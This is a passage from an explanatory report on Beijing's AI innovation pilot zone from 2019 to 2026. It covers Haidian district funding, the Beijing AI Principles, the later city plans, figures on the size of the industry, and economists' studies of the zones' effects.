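| Shanghai | 22 May 2019 | Science and education, settings for applying AI, large amounts of data, openness |
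| Hefei | 17 October 2019 | Speech technology, robotics, many experts |
| Deqing County | 2 November 2019 | Self-driving vehicles, smart farming, county government |

Beijing's strengths were the most academic of the four. The Ministry named no industry or use of AI for the capital, whereas Deqing, a county near Hangzhou, had a short list of practical fields. This matched Beijing's position in research but made its assignment broader and less testable. It is much harder to show that a city has become a global source of innovation, or that a pilot zone was the reason, than to show, after a few years, whether self-driving vehicles work on a county's roads.

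The letter to Shanghai also differed in substance. According to LexisNexis, the Ministry asked the city to develop practices others could reproduce and to advance the governance of AI. Neither request appears in LexisNexis's summary of the Beijing letter. Shanghai's science commission then chose health care, transport and residential communities as the main fields, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai launches nation's 2nd pilot zone for AI* (2019). Xinhua names the industry ministry as one of the bodies that announced the zone, although the Ministry of Science and Technology approved it. The industry ministry has its own programme of application zones, and Xinhua may have confused the two programmes.

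The Ministry approved a zone in Chongqing, in the southwest, in January 2020. That June, the city government sent an implementation plan for the zone to its districts and departments and published it. Beijing's closest equivalent was the 2017 guidance, which came out more than a year before Beijing's zone and was not written for it.

Pilot zones soon spread beyond Beijing. By March 2020, ten cities and one county had them, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *China beefs up construction of new-generation AI innovation dev. pilot area* (2020). In December 2021, Li Meng put the number at 17, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). That was close to the national goal, two years before the deadline.

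## Delivery and results, 2019 to 2026

### Money from Haidian

The Ministry gave the pilot zone no grant that is publicly known, so money for AI had to come mainly from the city and its districts. Haidian, home to most of Beijing's AI firms, made the most detailed offer on 17 May 2019, three months after the Ministry backed the zone. The Haidian District People's Government's *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists support for the pilot zone among its aims and sets these limits on grants:

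| Purpose | Maximum grant |
|---|---|
| Major research breakthrough | 200 million yuan, decided case by case |
| Core technology project, such as chips or algorithms | 10 million yuan |
| Open platform that other firms can build on | 10 million yuan |
| Demonstration of AI in an industry | 10 million yuan |
| Conference or competition | 30% of the cost, up to 5 million yuan |
| Research and testing costs, such as equipment and outside testing | 30% of the cost, up to 3 million yuan |
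| Approved technical standard | 3 million yuan |

The district also planned two investment funds. The first, a 2 billion yuan joint project with BAAI, was for companies founded by AI scientists. It is probably the start-up fund that the city was still planning in April. The second, of 1 billion yuan, would invest in AI projects directly and through other funds. Haidian also promised at least 1 million square metres of space for AI companies.

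These are ceilings and planned sizes, and actual spending may have been much lower. *Funding available for AI startups in Beijing* (Xin, 2019) reports that Haidian opened the scheme to applications on 28 October 2019, with up to $4.2 million available per application. That is about 30 million yuan, which matches 10 million a year for three years, the longest period of support the district offered for core technology. It is unclear how much the district paid out, or to whom.

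It is also hard to say how much the pilot zone influenced this. Zhongguancun already had an AI support policy in 2017, and Haidian had good reason to attract AI firms even without a national title. Still, no other known document both cites the zone and offers specific sums.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released its *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) on 25 May 2019, eight days after Haidian's measures, which do not deal with ethics. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who headed BAAI's ethics centre, led the drafting. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined BAAI in presenting the principles, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

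The principles ask developers to "do good", among other things, and call for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They are not binding, because the drafters proposed them "as an initiative" (*Beijing AI Principles*, 2019, reprinted in a journal) and a research institute cannot make rules for companies.

The Beijing AI principles were also part of an international trend. Google had published its principles almost a year earlier, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had published its own three days before, according to a timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019). TechNode called Beijing's version a step in the right direction but not enough.

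On 17 June 2019 China's central government issued its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. These eight principles were also aspirational. They came only three weeks after BAAI's, so their drafting had probably begun independently.

There is no evidence that the Beijing AI Principles led to binding rules. China later imposed duties on AI companies, but through national internet regulation. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's draft AI plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, mentions two of these duties: algorithm filing and safety assessments for online services that could sway public opinion. The Commission offered to guide companies through them.

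### The application zone and the 2023 plan

On 19 February 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made Beijing an application zone. According to China Banking News, which calls these areas "pilot zones", Beijing was in the second group, with Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. The first group was Shanghai, Shenzhen and Jinan. Beijing's assignment was more practical than the one from the science ministry. It covered core algorithms, basic software and smart infrastructure, with a focus on manufacturing, connected vehicles and city services.

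In the draft for 2023 to 2025, the Commission gave building both zones as a reason for the plan. It also admitted that original research was weak, that Beijing depended on others for some core technology, and that senior talent was scarce. The Economy Commission's 2018 white paper had named the same three problems. The draft added the fragmented commercial use of AI as a fourth.

Unlike the 2017 guidance, the draft has numerical targets. By 2025 the Commission wanted:

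- a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan, growing by more than 10% a year, and related industries of over 1 trillion yuan
- five to ten new "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion)
- more than 10,000 high-level researchers
- basic self-sufficiency in AI computing chips

The arrangements for carrying it out were also firmer. A task force under the vice-mayor for science would coordinate departments, and officials would write yearly work plans and follow up on them. The Commission tied its ethics task directly to the pilot zone, promising research on ethical norms, training in ethics review, and a second check by experts on reviews of high-risk research.

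In the draft, the Commission proposed to "explore" special funding for AI, so Beijing seems to have gone four years without the special fund that the Ministry required of later applicants. This raises doubts about how closely the city had followed the Ministry's rules for pilot zones.

The city government issued the final plan on 30 May 2023. It kept the targets of 300 billion yuan and 10% growth, according to Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023). The official English summary, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), has the same 16 tasks as the draft but mentions neither zone. The summary also omits the numbers, so it may leave out the zones only because it is short.

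### Plans for 2026 onward

The city presented the successor plan on 5 January 2026. It has nine programmes, on subjects such as research, computing, data, robotics and safety, and a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in about two years. In China City News, 王 (2026) lists further goals for the same period:

- a computing cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips
- at least 100 leading examples of AI in use
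- industry investment funds of over 200 billion yuan in total
- at least ten more listed AI companies and 20 more unicorns

The trillion-yuan target looks hard to reach. In March the city set a goal of over 550 billion yuan for 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). If both figures cover the same industry and the city only just meets the 2026 goal, output would have to grow by about 80% in 2027 to reach a trillion.

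Yang Xiuling, director of the Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, explained the January plan. This suggests that the city's general planning department now has a leading role in AI policy. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission still drafts plans closer to research. In January 2025 it released a draft plan on AI for science, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, which does not mention the pilot zone. By July 2026 the city had a plan on the same subject for 2026 to 2028. Its 18 tasks include building laboratories that run experiments autonomously, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research* (2026).

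### Reorganisation and the status of the pilot zone

By 2021 the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the Zhongguancun committee were working as one office, according to their joint annual report on open government (*北京市科学技术委员会、中关村科技园区管理委员会2021年政府信息公开工作年度报告*). Each kept its name and legal status. The change brought together research funding and the management of Zhongguancun, which removed one of the overlaps of 2017.

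The joint office handles research, the transfer of results to companies, and new-type institutes such as BAAI. The Economy Bureau handles industrial planning, markets and product promotion, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee*. The joint office's 2026 budget is 10.34 billion yuan, up 8.9% on the initial 2025 budget, partly because of more support for new-type institutes. The explanation published with the budget, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市科学技术委员会2026年度部门预算信息公开*, gives no separate sum for AI or the pilot zone.

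In a national reform in March 2023, the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee all science policy, and the government moved some of the Ministry's work elsewhere (Naughton, 2023). Under the State Council's proposal, the industry ministry took over planning for high-tech industry and supervising high-tech zones. The Ministry kept basic research, major national science projects and regional innovation systems. The industry ministry later set up a high-tech department with a division for future industries, according to China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*.

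The State Council's summary of the reform does not mention the AI pilot zones. They seem more likely to count as regional innovation, which the Ministry kept, than as high-tech industry, which it lost. But the industry ministry is now responsible for the application zones, the high-tech zones and most policy on AI companies.

There is no known announcement that Beijing's pilot zone has closed, and no known published evaluation or yearly summary of its work. The 2023 draft is the latest known city document to give the zone a specific task. The zone most likely still exists as a title that officials can cite to support other plans, with little or no separate administration.

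### BAAI after 2019

BAAI's results are better documented. In its first three years it helped produce more than 1,470 papers, applied for 78 Chinese patents and obtained 44 of them, according to Beijing Daily. By late 2021 it had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers in addition to its part-time scholars, so it had become more than a grant-making body.

Its best-known work from this period is Wudao, released in 2021, which Beijing Daily describes as China's first home-grown model with over a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Wudao was an engineering achievement and an early Chinese move into very large models, but its parameter count shows little about how well it worked. The total for papers probably includes work that scholars would have done at their universities anyway.

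The institute wants to be among the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years of its founding, and to help make Beijing one of the top three AI cities by 2028. It has not said which ranking it will use.

### The 2020 goals

The city set seven main goals in the 2017 guidance, and only some can be measured.

| Goal for 2020 | Measurable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| World's advanced level overall | Partly | Plausible for research, unclear for applications |
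| Some key technologies leading the world | Only if the city had named them | Unclear |
| Landmark results in basic theory | Only by expert judgement | Probably missed |
| Research leaders with international influence | Yes, by citations or prizes | Probably met |
| A group of distinctive, innovative companies | Loosely, as the city set no number | Met, but largely true already in 2017 |
| AI innovation centre with global influence, in outline | Loosely, by rankings | Arguably met |
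| Important new source of growth | Yes, by share of the city's growth | Plausible |

The best evidence on the level of research covers China as a whole. In its *人工智能发展报告 2020*, Tsinghua University's AI institute (清华大学人工智能研究院) found that China was close behind the United States in more than ten fields, including machine learning, language processing and chips. China published more papers than any other country on multimedia and the internet of things, but still had to catch up in fields including robotics and the theory of computation. Beijing had many of the country's strongest institutes, so it probably did at least as well as China overall. But publishing the most papers in a field is weak evidence of having the best technology.

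Rankings offer limited evidence of whether Beijing achieved its goal of global influence. The city ranked third worldwide in a 2022 index of science and innovation centres led by the Nature group, according to the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *市科委、中关村管委会2022年度工作总结*. The index covers science in general, so Beijing would probably rank high even if its AI sector were middling.

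The Commission's own 2023 draft is the strongest evidence against full success. It repeats several of the old goals with a new date and lowers one of them. The city had wanted its AI as a whole to reach the world's advanced level by 2020, but the draft sets that goal for only "some" technologies and applied research by 2025. Officials often reuse phrases from plan to plan, so the wording alone proves little. The draft's admission that original research was still weak is stronger evidence, because basic theory was a main focus of the guidance.

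### Current figures for the industry

Beijing reached its 2025 target for the core AI industry a year early. Output was nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025). A preliminary estimate in the Commission's November 2025 white paper put output for 2025 at over 450 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). Beijing had also registered 183 large AI models, more than any other Chinese city.

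The Economy Bureau counted 1,048 "core" AI firms in October 2022, according to China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023).

| Date | AI firms in Beijing | Share of China's total, as stated |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 1,070 | 26% |
| October 2022 | 1,048 | 29% |
| 2024 | Over 2,400 | Half |
| 2025 | Over 2,500 | About half |

The count of AI companies in Beijing fell between 2018 and 2022 and then more than doubled in two years, but the sector itself did not follow that pattern. The 2022 count probably left out companies that only use AI, and the later counts must use a broader definition. The city announced the recent totals without defining an AI company or saying whether the industry's "scale" means revenue. China Daily calls the 450 billion yuan the total AI industry, while 王 calls it the core industry.

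National figures also cast doubt on the claim that Beijing has half the national total. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said China had more than 6,200 AI firms and a core AI industry of over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). On those totals, Beijing had about 40% of the firms and 38% of the output. The city and the industry ministry may define AI differently, but Beijing's share is very large either way.

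### Studies of pilot-zone effects

Several economists have tried to measure what the pilot zones achieved. Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in zone cities with the change elsewhere:

effect = (zone cities after − zone cities before) − (other cities after − other cities before)

If a measure rises by 30 points in zone cities and by 20 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 10 points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

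Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, used the method to study cities' ability to withstand shocks. Three other studies looked at companies. Ren Yuxin and He Zhengchu (2025), in *城市数智化发展与企业新质生产力*, studied "new quality productive forces", an official term for growth based on innovation. Ren Xianjing and Wang Feng (2025), in *人工智能试验区建设如何影响企业绿色治理绩效？*, studied environmental performance. Lin (2026), in *Enhancing Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Technology via Innovation-Driven Policies*, studied companies' AI technology, the outcome closest to the policy's purpose.

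| Study | Sample | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and Cai | 283 cities, 2010–2023 | Resilience index up by 0.038 |
| Ren Yuxin and He Zhengchu | 2,860 listed companies, 2016–2022 | Positive |
| Ren Xianjing and Wang Feng | Listed companies, 2015–2023 | Positive |
| Lin | Companies | Positive |

The range of reported benefits is a reason for caution, since it would be surprising if a designation with no known budget had made cities more resilient and companies both greener and more productive. The Ministry chose cities with strong universities and large AI industries, which may have been improving faster anyway. Researchers can check whether zone cities and others followed similar trends beforehand, but this doesn't rule out the effects of other AI policies, including the application zones, that many of these cities adopted at around the same time.

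The results are even weaker evidence about Beijing alone, because they are averages over all the zones, and no other Chinese city is similar enough to show how Beijing would have developed without one. Studies of listed companies also leave out the young start-ups that made up much of Beijing's AI industry. Research on a related policy gives mixed evidence. Li and Sun (2026), in *Future Industrial Policy and Artificial Intelligence Development*, found that local plans for "future industries" did more for AI where it was less developed, which suggests that a strong city may gain less. But they also found larger effects in eastern China, where Beijing is.

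### Whether the industry would have grown anyway

Officials argue that the state can do things companies and universities do not do well on their own. At BAAI's 2019 conference, vice-minister Li Meng described the zones as a way to bring AI into the economy, according to Huanqiu. Vice-mayor Yin Yong said BAAI would bring top scientists together, and pointed to the city's help for business, including "service managers" who take companies' requests to the right departments. Pan Pengdan, of the China Information Association, told 王 that Beijing's results were closely tied to national strategy and the city's earlier planning.

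Policy may not deserve most of the credit. Beijing was already receiving over half of China's AI investment before it issued the guidance in 2017. Baidu and ByteDance, whose models are now among the best known in China, were established companies before they backed BAAI. DigiChina thought in 2020 that few other cities could match Beijing's companies and research institutions. The boom in large models after 2022 also helped AI companies in many countries, including countries without a pilot zone.

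This second view is more convincing on the size of the industry. The official case is stronger for BAAI, which depended on the Commission's money and built its own research staff, although some of its scholars would surely have done similar work at their universities. A fairer test of the grants would compare companies that Haidian or the Commission funded with similar Beijing companies whose applications they rejected.
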